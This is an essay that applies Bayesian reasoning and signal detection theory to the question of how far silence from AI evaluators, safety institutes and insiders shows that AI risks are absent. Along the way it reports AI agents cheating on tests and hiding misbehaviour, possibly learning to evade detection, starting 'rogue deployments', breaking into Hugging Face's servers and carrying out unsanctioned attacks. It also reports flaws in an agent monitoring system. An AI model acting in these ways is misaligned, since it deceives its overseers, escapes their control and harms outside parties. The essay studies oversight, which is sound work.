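# What the silence of cautious evaluators and whistleblowers tells us about undisclosed AI risks

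## The inference from silence and who would have to speak

An inference from silence treats the absence of a report as evidence that there was nothing to report. In AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, this inference arises when a person or organization that is quick to warn has examined an AI system and not warned about a particular danger. An alarm is a public statement that a specific danger exists or may exist. Silence is the absence of an alarm about a given danger from someone who might have raised one. How much such silence should reassure anyone depends on many things besides how quick the observer is to warn.

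The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for abilities that could lead to people losing control of them, is known for early warnings. The main finding of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Five weeks later, METR (2026) summarised its tests of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that the model had been caught cheating on test tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had run in the same set-up, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR wrote nothing about whether agents running GPT-5.6 Sol might break into another company's computers. *Brief independent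 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, about two weeks after the summary appeared, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A reader who took METR's silence in June as a sign that such an attack was unlikely would have been mistaken, but METR had not invited that inference.

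### The five premises

Spelled out, the reader's reasoning has five premises:

1. The watcher looks where the danger would be.
2. It would notice the danger.
3. Having noticed, it would be alarmed, since it overreacts if anything.
4. Being alarmed, it would be free and willing to speak.
5. The public would have heard by now.

If the watcher is silent, these premises imply that the danger is less likely than it seemed before. They don't rule it out, because every premise is a matter of degree.

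The June case casts doubt on most of these premises. METR's staff had tested the model's capabilities rather than its alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend), because they thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophe for current models. Premise 1 was therefore weak for any danger that lay in how the model would choose to behave. Premise 2 was also weak. METR usually measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust and relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress.

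Premise 3 looks safe for an organisation like METR, but even an organisation known for raising alarms can find bad conduct reassuring. METR noticed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and reasoned that if OpenAI's safety practices revealed such overt misconduct, they would probably reveal worse misconduct too. On premise 4, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, although METR reports that the company's review changed none. Premise 5 is about delay. METR's assessment of the four companies covered a period that ended on 16 March and was published on 19 May.

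The inference from silence can still be reasonable, and METR uses it. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion, in part because of "the lack of public reports" of the model automating any key field. This case favours the inference because many people outside Anthropic were using the model, and the automation of a whole research field would be hard to miss and hard to keep quiet. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also includes "noteworthy absences of evidence" in the evidence for its May risk assessment, both on what agents can do and on what they might attempt.

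### How much a silence can shift the odds

A kitchen smoke detector illustrates the arithmetic. A woman upstairs smells burning. She thinks there is a one in five chance that the kitchen is on fire and a four in five chance that someone has burnt the toast, so her prior odds of a fire, the odds before she takes the detector into account, are 1 to 4. The detector's sensitivity, the share of real dangers that set off an alarm, is 95%. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, is 30%.

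This time she hears nothing. The detector stays quiet in 5% of fires and in 70% of toast burnings. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio of silence, the probability of silence if the danger exists over its probability if it does not:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate) = 0.05 ÷ 0.70 = 1/14

To get the posterior odds, the odds once she has allowed for the silence, she multiplies:

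posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 1/14 = 1/56

Her estimate of the chance of a fire drops from 20% to just under 2%.

A ratio below 1 should reassure her, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio above 1 means that silence is more common when the danger is real, so silence should worry her. METR describes something close to this last case in the GPT-5.6 Sol summary. It writes that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the models may have learned to evade detection. METR is discussing monitoring systems rather than people, but the same calculation applies.

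Now suppose the woman cannot remember when she last changed the battery and thinks there is a one in five chance that it is dead. A detector with a dead battery is always silent. The probability of silence is then 24% in a fire and 76% without one, so the ratio rises from 1/14 to about 1/3, and the chance of fire after a silence is about 7% instead of 2%. Even a detector that worked perfectly with a good battery could not bring the ratio below one fifth, the chance that the battery is dead. Doubt about whether a watcher is working at all limits how low the ratio can go, and for AI evaluators this doubt is often larger than doubt about their skill.

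In this scheme, the five premises are the parts of sensitivity. For a real danger to lead to a public alarm, the watcher must look, notice, become alarmed and speak, and the news must arrive in time. The chance of all five is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If each step has a 90% chance, the product is 59%, so the watcher stays silent on about four in ten real dangers. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the likelihood ratio of its silence is about 0.46. That cuts the odds of danger by a little more than half, whereas the smoke detector's silence cut them fourteenfold. These figures are only illustrative, but a watcher's silence can be weak evidence of safety even when the watcher is quite good at every step.

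### Who would have to speak

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release, and has privileged access to how companies develop them. Its research covers cyber attacks, safeguards against misuse, and models' ability to evade control and influence people's views. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, and developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date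 from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test AI companies' models or review their safety claims. METR is one, and it takes no payment for this work. The web page for METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models. METR wrote twelve in partnership with the developer and three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company involvement. None covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although the May risk report covered Google and Meta. On the basis of that list, METR's silence about a danger peculiar to an xAI model is very weak evidence that no such danger exists.

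Apollo Research, another evaluator, studies whether models covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo and METR work with some of its internal resources. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewarded subversion and whether models have attempted it in internal use. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. This access bears directly on premises 1 and 2.

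Insiders, the current and former employees and contractors with non-public knowledge of a company, can see the most. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Insiders also see things sooner. After the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI employee told TIME magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cited this remark as a sign that companies may not report every incident they find. A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, regulator or journalist. Only a public report counts as an alarm, so an employee who has told a manager everything may look the same to outsiders as one who has seen nothing.

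### What is not silence

Readers can easily mistake a watcher's public statement for silence, or its silence for satisfaction. Both mistakes are possible with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model contains an explicit all-clear, the company's overall assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. METR (2026), summarising its own tests of the same model, wrote that it had not attempted to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Someone skimming the two documents would find a statement of low risk and no objection from METR, and might conclude that METR agreed, when it had in fact declared a gap. Where a watcher states that it did not look, premise 1 fails and the likelihood ratio of its silence is 1. A month later, METR published a review of a section on misalignment from Anthropic's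 August risk report.

An all-clear is usually better evidence than silence, because it shows that somebody looked, formed a view and was willing to put their name to it. But it needs careful reading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. All-clears also go out of date. In December 2025, the UK government announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Within a year, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The earlier statement may still have been true of the models it covered.

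In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung, two of AISI's leaders, wrote that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates", that it never endorses the safety of a particular model, and that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. An institute with that policy will stay silent about safe models and possibly about some dangerous ones too.

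A refusal to comment, or a stated inability to, differs from plain silence, which leaves readers unable to tell a withheld finding from no finding. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this in its opening and includes a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know that something is missing and roughly what.

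Some warnings are too general to identify a specific danger. The employees who spoke to Mills said that internal models were becoming too powerful to release safely, and described broad problems, such as models that game their rewards or hide their reasoning. Such a warning is a reason to raise the prior odds of many dangers at once, but it doesn't make the silence about any one of them, such as help with biological weapons, more informative. It may even make that silence harder to interpret, since a person who warns in general terms could be withholding the specifics.

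Both evaluators and employees were warning about AI risks in late 2026. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Two days later METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents, and in October METR described new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Any inference from silence therefore has to be about a specific danger, in a given model or company, that none of these people have mentioned.

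People are evidently speaking, which makes premise 4 easier to believe but does less to support premise 2. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator may talk freely about everything it can measure and stay quiet about the rest because it has no way to measure it.

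## When absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence

The smoke detector's silence was reassuring because of the figures chosen for it, but the direction of the shift follows from a single assumption. Write D for the danger and A for an alarm that reaches the public, and suppose only that an alarm is more probable if the danger is real than if it isn't:

P(A | D) > P(A | not D)

If the watcher either raises an alarm or stays silent, the probability of silence is 1 minus the probability of an alarm. Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality:

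P(silence | D) < P(silence | not D)

The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore below 1, so the reader's odds of danger must fall unless she was already certain. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls the underlying rule the "risk principle", which holds that any test that could count in favour of a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

A second way to see the result is to treat the reader's present estimate as an average of the two estimates she might end up with, each weighted by how likely she is to end up with it:

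P(D) = P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | silence) × P(silence)

If an alarm would raise a reader's estimate of the danger, silence must lower it, but the two changes can differ enormously in size. Suppose a watcher raises an alarm in 1% of dangerous cases and 0.1% of harmless ones. If the reader's initial estimate is 20%, an alarm raises it to 71%, while silence lowers it only to 19.9%. That silence is strictly evidence of absence, but it is too weak to act on.

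### Where the familiar slogan goes wrong

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a popular motto. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) notes that Donald Rumsfeld used it about Iraqi weapons and Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life elsewhere. Stephens argues that the motto is false whenever a person is uncertain about a hypothesis, looks for evidence that is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and takes into account everything else she knows.

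His example is a cabin in the snow. If there are no tracks around it, probably no bear has visited lately. But if the owner has a friend staying who likes to cover up bear tracks, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so the owner learns nothing from it. Similarly, because companies can redact evaluators' reports, a report that mentions no problem is weaker evidence that none exists, though it is still some evidence.

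The second condition also fails if the owner never looks outside, because he then sees no tracks in either case. Stephens makes the same point about drugs. If no one has looked for a harmful side effect, the lack of evidence for it is not even slight evidence that the drug is harmless. He suspects the motto owes some of its appeal to statistics, where a trial can fail to find a difference between a drug and a placebo because its design gave it little chance of finding one.

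Stephens concedes that his argument gives only the direction of the change. The size of the change matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on an evaluator's silence, and philosophers disagree about how much anyone can know about it. Elliott Sober, in the 2009 paper to which Strevens was replying, read the motto charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. His main example was the search for fossils intermediate between two species. Finding one supports the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, so by the risk principle, failing to find one must count against it. But fossils form rarely and expeditions miss most of them, so failing to find one may be only very weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

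Strevens thinks that scientists can reasonably disagree about how much a failed search should change their views, and that this is a more basic problem than the evidence being weak. He imagines an expedition that completes its planned digging and reports that it found no intermediate form. (If the expedition has not reported yet, or never reached the site, there is no evidence to discuss.) The probability of that report if the intermediate form did exist depends on where the animals lived, how their remains might have fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists can reasonably disagree about each of these.

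This difficulty mostly doesn't arise when a search succeeds. The probability of finding a fossil is the probability that the form existed, times the probability that it fossilised, times the probability that the expedition found it. The last two factors are about the same whether or not the species share an ancestor, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. They don't cancel when the search fails. Alarms and silences differ in much the same way. If METR publishes an alarm along with records of what a model did, readers can judge the records without knowing how likely METR was to come across them, but they need to know that likelihood to judge METR's silence.

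Strevens concludes, on behalf of the statisticians whose motto he is interpreting, that absence of evidence is never objective evidence of absence, because agreement about the direction of a change is worth little without some agreement about its size. He admits that this is extreme. It implies that fruitless searching never counts scientifically against a thing's existence unless the searchers have looked everywhere it could be. People who must decide whether to use an AI model can't wait for such an exhaustive search, but they can at least state their assumptions so that others can dispute them.

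### The five premises as a chain

We can estimate how often a watcher would stay silent about a real danger from the five premises in the previous section, since an alarm reaches the public only if all five hold. If each holds with probability 80%, given that the earlier ones held, an alarm reaches the public in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of dangerous cases, and the other 67% are silent. If the watcher is also silent in 90% of safe cases, the likelihood ratio of silence is 0.67 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.75. Silence then lowers a 20% prior probability of danger only to about 16%.

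| Chance that each link holds | Alarm reaches the public if the danger is real | Likelihood ratio of silence | A 20% prior falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.75 | 16% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.46 | 10% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 | 6% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 | 1% |

Few people could say confidently whether an evaluator's links hold 80% or 95% of the time, yet its silence is almost no evidence at 80% and cuts the risk by more than two thirds at 95%. This is Strevens's complaint in numerical form. A reader who can't decide between the two rows may give each an even chance and average the probabilities of silence, which puts the risk at about 11%. Another reader could weight the rows differently, and neither could show the other to be wrong. But they would know what they disagreed about and could check some of it, such as whether the evaluator had access to the model's internal use.

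A single bad link limits how much evidence silence provides, as the doubtful battery did for the smoke detector. If four links are perfect but the watcher is free to speak only half the time, the ratio is 0.56 and the 20% prior falls to 12%.

Silence stops being evidence when each link has a probability of about 63%, because real dangers then produce alarms in 10% of cases, the same rate as harmless ones, and the ratio is 1. This calculation keeps the false alarm rate fixed, but whatever stops a watcher from voicing justified alarms probably suppresses false ones too. In that case the ratio rises towards 1 as speaking gets harder, but may not reach it. The 10% false alarm rate also depends on how easily the watcher becomes alarmed, which affects the third link as well.

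### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people never read an evaluator's report, so when no newspaper or colleague has mentioned a danger, they conclude that there probably isn't one. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has worked out when such reasoning is sound. His *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply in two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. The friend was wrong because the fall had received little coverage. But someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can safely assume that it still stands, because a collapse would be widely reported.

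*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for treating the absence of a report as evidence that something did not happen. A source must exist that would report the matter; it must cover such matters reliably; it must have had enough time to investigate and report; no report has come; and the person drawing the inference must be in a position to receive a report if there were one. In a 2023 interview with Iran Daily, *Scholars need brutally honest feedbacks to keep them honest*, Goldberg gave examples of the conditions about time and position. Nobody can expect the *New York Times* to know what happened in Chicago fifteen minutes ago, and a man in a remote house in Michigan without newspapers or internet can't infer anything from the fact that he has heard no news.

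Goldberg's conditions about the source and its coverage roughly match the first two premises, that the watcher looks and notices, and his conditions about time and placement roughly match the fifth. He says less about whether the source is free to speak. This matters little for newspapers, which normally want to print what they discover, but when a company can redact an evaluator's report, the argument needs a separate premise that the evaluator is free to speak.

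Levy (2026) shows in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* that coverage also varies with the size and obscurity of the news. Suppose a video claims that the accepted range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles is 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than 2.5 to 4. A viewer can't dismiss this on the ground that she would have heard about it, because no newspaper would have reported so small a revision. She can't dismiss a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini that way either, because the subject is too obscure. Levy thinks she can safely reason this way about the broad outlines of science that bear on public policy.

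By that standard, a member of the public can reject a rumour that an AI model shut down a national power grid last week. A claim that a particular model tampers with its own logs in one test out of fifty is closer to the Santorini case, because specialists could have been discussing the finding for months without her hearing about it.

Levy adds that this reasoning is good only when the sources are reliable and news actually spreads, and that people may be unable to tell from their own perspective whether either is true. Goldberg's friend followed the news closely and felt well informed. For AI risks, then, feeling up to date is a poor substitute for finding out who was looking for them.

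### What historians ask of a silent document

Historians face a harder version of this problem because they can't ask a dead author why he left something out. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, reports three conditions for treating silence as evidence that an event didn't happen, which John Lange drew from handbooks of historical method in 1966. There must be a surviving document that doesn't mention the event. Its author must have meant to list every event of that kind. And the event must be one the author could not have overlooked.

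METR's June summary on GPT-5.6 Sol does not meet Lange's requirement about the author's intention, because METR set out to report on the model's capabilities, not to list everything that might go wrong. Evaluators would come much closer to meeting Lange's requirements if they listed each danger they had tested for and gave each result. Readers could then treat a blank entry as a finding or a declared gap.

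The omissions in Paul of Tarsus's letters are hard to interpret because his intention is unclear. He wrote a great deal about Jesus but almost nothing about Jesus's life, and he never mentions the parables, the virgin birth or the trial. He may not have heard of them, but Duncan lists several other possible reasons. Paul may have thought the stories too well known to repeat, or inferior to his own revelation, or awkward for what he wanted to teach. Evaluators and whistleblowers can have similar motives. An evaluator may leave a danger out of a report because everyone in the field already worries about it, and an outsider may read the omission as good news.

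Duncan concludes that arguments of this kind depend heavily on the authority of whoever makes them, because nobody can quantify what Paul "would have mentioned". He finds the same weakness in Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", where Sherlock Holmes infers from a guard dog's failure to bark that the horse thief was someone the dog knew. But the dog might have been asleep, or drugged like the stable boy, and the witnesses might have missed a bark. Holmes checked none of this, and Dr Watson and the police inspector accepted his inference because of his authority. The inference was still useful because it led him to better evidence. Similarly, a puzzling silence from an evaluator can be a reason to ask questions.

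### When silence is ominous

On 21 February 1942, Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco about Americans of Japanese descent. A questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that a fifth column was timing its attack as Japan had timed Pearl Harbor. The government interned Japanese Americans during the war.

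In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the risk principle to the exchange, which he takes from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A fifth column might well hold back for a time, but people who are not plotting anything are even less likely to commit sabotage, so the absence of sabotage made a fifth column less probable.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that Warren may have had more than two possibilities in mind. Suppose he gave a 60% chance to there being no saboteurs, 20% to scattered saboteurs acting alone and 20% to a disciplined network, and that the chances of no sabotage by February in those three cases were 100%, 20% and 90%. After a quiet winter, the chance of a disciplined network rises from 20% to 22%, because the quiet nearly rules out scattered saboteurs. But the chance that there are saboteurs of any kind falls from 40% to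 27%. So even the most charitable version of Warren's argument falls far short of justifying internment.

Warren's reasoning also implies that if quiet was evidence for the disciplined network, a few small, clumsy acts of sabotage would have been evidence against it, and he would have had to find them reassuring in that respect. One reader wished that somebody at the hearing had asked him what he would accept as evidence that there was no fifth column. If the answer is nothing, his conclusion rests on his prior alone.

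METR said, in the remark quoted earlier, that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved far less often. This resembles Warren's argument, but METR accepts the awkward consequence that visible misbehaviour should be reassuring, and it took some comfort from how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was to see. Its reasoning is consistent, and it is right if a sudden drop in visible misbehaviour is more likely to come from models that have learned to hide it than from models that have improved, which evidence could settle either way.

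Silence most clearly justifies suspicion when a source that routinely speaks stops speaking. Duncan observes that a silence becomes an "incident", something that needs explaining, when it breaks a pattern. A numerical example supports this. The watcher whose links each hold 80% of the time raises alarms about 33% of real dangers and 10% of harmless cases. Suppose it also publishes an all-clear in 60% of safe cases and, by mistake, in 10% of dangerous ones. It then publishes nothing in 57% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, so a reader who initially puts the probability of danger at 20% should raise it to about 32%.

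With this watcher, an alarm and a silence both raise the probability of danger. That doesn't break the rule, because there is now a third possible outcome, an all-clear, which lowers her estimate to 4%. If alarm and silence were the only possible outcomes, they couldn't both raise the probability. However many outcomes there are, if any of them raises it, at least one other must lower it.

The example also shows that counting only the missing alarm can mislead a reader. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) proves a related result about arguments. Suppose a person is unsure how many good arguments exist for a hypothesis, and more of them would make the hypothesis both likelier and easier to support. Her failure to find any then counts against it. But if she has also failed to find arguments against the hypothesis, the paper warns that ignoring this is usually selective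 reasoning. Similarly, when a watcher habitually gives all-clears, the absence of one can be stronger evidence of danger than the absence of an alarm is of safety.

### How people read a source's silence

Experiments can test whether people reason about silence in roughly this way. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, proposed that listeners see a silent source as torn between what he wants others to believe and the need to be accurate. For example, a man whose partner accuses him of an affair would like to deny it. If he says nothing, a listener may infer that he is reluctant to lie, and therefore that the accusation is true. In their model, the inference is stronger when the source is knowledgeable and has something to lose by being inaccurate.

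In their first study, 325 British participants each read eight dialogues about a politician who ignored a question on his government's tax reforms. The researchers varied three things. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member who did not work on finance. He was questioned either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or by a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, which he would have liked to confirm, or whether they had worsened its debt, which he would have liked to deny. A separate group of 49 people supplied the starting beliefs for the model.

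Participants' answers moved away from whatever the politician would have wanted to say, and moved further when he was the minister or was speaking in parliament. The model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight dialogues. With only eight averages, this figure is less impressive than it sounds, but the individual answers showed the same pattern.

In the second study, which the researchers ran first, participants read that a man called Keith had said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had committed some offence at work. The scenarios varied whether Keith was Carl's friend or enemy, whether he worked with Carl daily or rarely saw him, and whether he was asked at an official enquiry or at a party. A programming error threw some participants out partway through, which left 939 answers from 185 people instead of the planned 1,696 from 212.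 The results fitted the model when Keith was a friend but partly contradicted it when he was an enemy. Under the model, an enemy's silence should have been the strongest evidence of Carl's innocence when Keith knew Carl's work well and was asked at the enquiry, but participants drew the stronger inference when he barely knew Carl's work or was at the party.

The enemy resembles a cautious AI evaluator because both are inclined to accuse but have not done so. The model therefore fails in the case where it would be most useful here. Young and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought Keith was holding back out of loyalty or fear of reprisals from colleagues, but none of the versions of the model they tried with such a constraint reproduced the results. If that explanation is right, participants were considering whether Keith was free to speak, as the fourth premise requires.

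Both studies measured what people infer, which may differ from what they should infer. In both, someone had also asked the source a direct question. An evaluator that nobody has asked about a particular danger has not avoided answering, so readers can infer less from its silence than from Keith's.

### Several silent watchers

Usually more than one watcher is silent. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the watchers are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the danger was real, one watcher's silence would not make another's more likely. If five independent watchers each have a ratio of 0.75 and all are silent, the combined ratio is about 0.24, and a 20% prior falls to between 5% and 6%.

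Watchers of AI companies are often not independent of one another. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that national news agencies rely on global agencies, which rely on reporters in the field. If the reporter misses a story, every agency downstream misses it too, so the silence of ten newspapers may be evidence from only one reporter. Similarly, METR relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores in judging GPT-5.6 Sol, and a second evaluator who relied on those scores would repeat any error in them. Evaluators can also depend on a company for the same kind of access, or share a belief, such as that capability is what limits catastrophe, that leads them all to neglect testing how a model tends to behave.

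Suppose all the watchers share the first link, whether they can look in the right place. There is an 80% chance that the company gives adequate access to all of them and a 20% chance that it gives it to none. With access, each watcher independently raises an alarm in 41% of dangerous cases and 12.5% of safe ones, and without it, none of them does. Silence from any one watcher is exactly as informative as before, with a ratio of about 0.75. But silence from all five now has a combined ratio of 0.42 instead of 0.23, and lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 9.5%.

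Adding more silent watchers eventually pushes the estimate back up. With twenty, it is about 16%, the same as with one. This is because twenty watchers with proper access would almost certainly have raised at least one false alarm, even about a safe model. If none of them has raised any alarm, the most likely explanation is that none had proper access. A reader would then learn more from one additional watcher with a different source of information, such as an insider or a large body of ordinary users, than from another twenty who depend on the same access.

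## What a habit of overreacting does to the meaning of silence

The third premise was that a watcher who noticed a danger would be alarmed by it, because this watcher, if anything, overreacts. Many people rest the whole inference on that premise. They reason that if someone who panics about everything hasn't panicked about this, it is probably fine. Whether this follows depends on why the watcher panics so often.

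Two smoke detectors can give equally many false alarms, each going off half the time someone burns toast, for different reasons. One reacts to the faintest trace of smoke. The other has a loose wire, so it goes off at odd moments and only slightly more often when there is smoke. In a real fire, the sensitive detector will almost certainly sound, but the faulty one may well stay quiet, so only the sensitive detector's silence is strong evidence that there is no fire.

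A sensitive detector has a low alarm threshold, so it needs little apparent evidence of danger to go off. A faulty one has poor discrimination, meaning it responds to dangerous and harmless cases in much the same way. An evaluator can have either trait or both, and a long list of false alarms isn't enough to tell which.

### Low thresholds and poor discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research in the 1950s, separates the two traits. Suppose each case leaves the watcher with an overall impression of danger that can be written as a single number. Among harmless cases, these impressions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among dangerous cases, they follow a curve of the same width whose mean is higher by an amount called d-prime (d′). The larger d′ is, the less the curves overlap and the better the watcher discriminates. The watcher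 raises an alarm whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, c. If Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x, then:

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

likelihood ratio of silence = Φ(c − d′) ÷ Φ(c)

A watcher who raises the alarm in half of harmless cases has a threshold of 0. If she is skilled, with a d′ of 2, her sensitivity is about 98% and the likelihood ratio of her silence is 0.023 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.05. If she is unskilled, with a d′ of 0.5, her sensitivity is 69% and the ratio is 0.31 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.62. A reader who initially puts the probability of danger at 20% should lower it to about 1% after the skilled watcher's silence, but only to 13% after the unskilled watcher's.

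| Threshold (c) | False alarm rate | Sensitivity if d′ = 2 | Ratio of silence if d′ = 2 | Sensitivity if d′ = 0.5 | Ratio of silence if d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 99.9% | 0.01 | 93% | 0.42 |
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 0.05 | 69% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.19 | 31% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 0.51 | 7% | 0.95 |

Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm makes silence more reassuring for both the poor and the skilled watcher, so the popular intuition is partly right. But the poor watcher has to raise the alarm in 72% of harmless cases before her silence halves the odds of danger. The skilled watcher's silence reduces the odds by nearly as much with a false alarm rate of 2%.

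A high false alarm rate can even be a symptom of poor skill. A watcher who wants to keep the expected cost of her mistakes as low as possible should raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio of what she has seen exceeds this value:

(probability of safety ÷ probability of danger) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed danger)

Suppose the probability of danger is 20% and a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The likelihood-ratio threshold for raising the alarm is then 4 × 1/20, or 0.2. Two watchers with these same priorities would both be sensible to follow this rule, but one with a d′ of 2 would raise the alarm in about 42% of harmless cases, and one with a d′ of 0.5 would raise it in more than 99%. The second watcher is hardly ever silent because she can so rarely rule danger out.

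A watcher's false alarms may come from a low threshold for raising the alarm or from a poor ability to tell real dangers from harmless events. To find out which, a reader also needs to know how many real dangers the watcher missed, because the false alarm rate alone does not determine d′, the measure of that ability.

The model may also overstate how informative a skilled watcher's silence is. It assumes that every real danger shifts her impression upwards, but some may leave no trace in anything she can examine. If one real danger in ten looks to her exactly like a harmless case, the ratio for a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 0 rises from 0.05 to 0.14. Lowering the threshold further can't bring it below 0.10.

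### Tornado forecasters and auditors

The US National Weather Service has a reputation for warning of tornadoes that never come, and its own targets allow for it. The service aims for at most 71% of its tornado warnings to prove false, and for its warnings to cover at least 72% of tornado activity. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that since fiscal year 2011 it had met the target for false alarms in 9 of 12 years and had not met the target for detection at all. The detection figures in NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a public dataset from the service's parent agency, include values from 57% to 64%. That leaves roughly four tenths of tornado activity without a warning. (The official measure averages the share of each tornado's track that a warning covered,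 minute by minute, so a late warning earns partial credit.)

So forecasters whose warnings are mostly false still miss a great deal. The 71% target applies to the false alarm ratio, the share of alarms that turn out false. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, and it can be far lower. *From Vision to Value* (Graham, 2026), a presentation by the service's director, lists 3,014 tornado warnings and 23,434 severe thunderstorm warnings for 2025. If 70% of the tornado warnings were false, that is about 2,100 false alarms. If each severe thunderstorm warning was for a threatening storm that produced no tornado, there were about 25,500 harmless cases, and the false alarm rate was only about 8%. Most tornado warnings are false because harmless storms vastly outnumber tornadoes. The 8% is a crude estimate, since one storm can prompt several warnings and some of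 those thunderstorms did produce tornadoes, but these errors are too small to explain the gap between 70% and 8%.

With a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 8%, the forecasters' silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.43. In the signal detection model, these figures imply a respectable d′ of about 1.6 and a threshold well above the midpoint between the two curves, which means the forecasters are reluctant to warn. To reach 72% detection without getting better at telling storms apart, they would have to let the false alarm rate rise to about 15%. More than three quarters of their warnings would then be false, so they would miss the other target.

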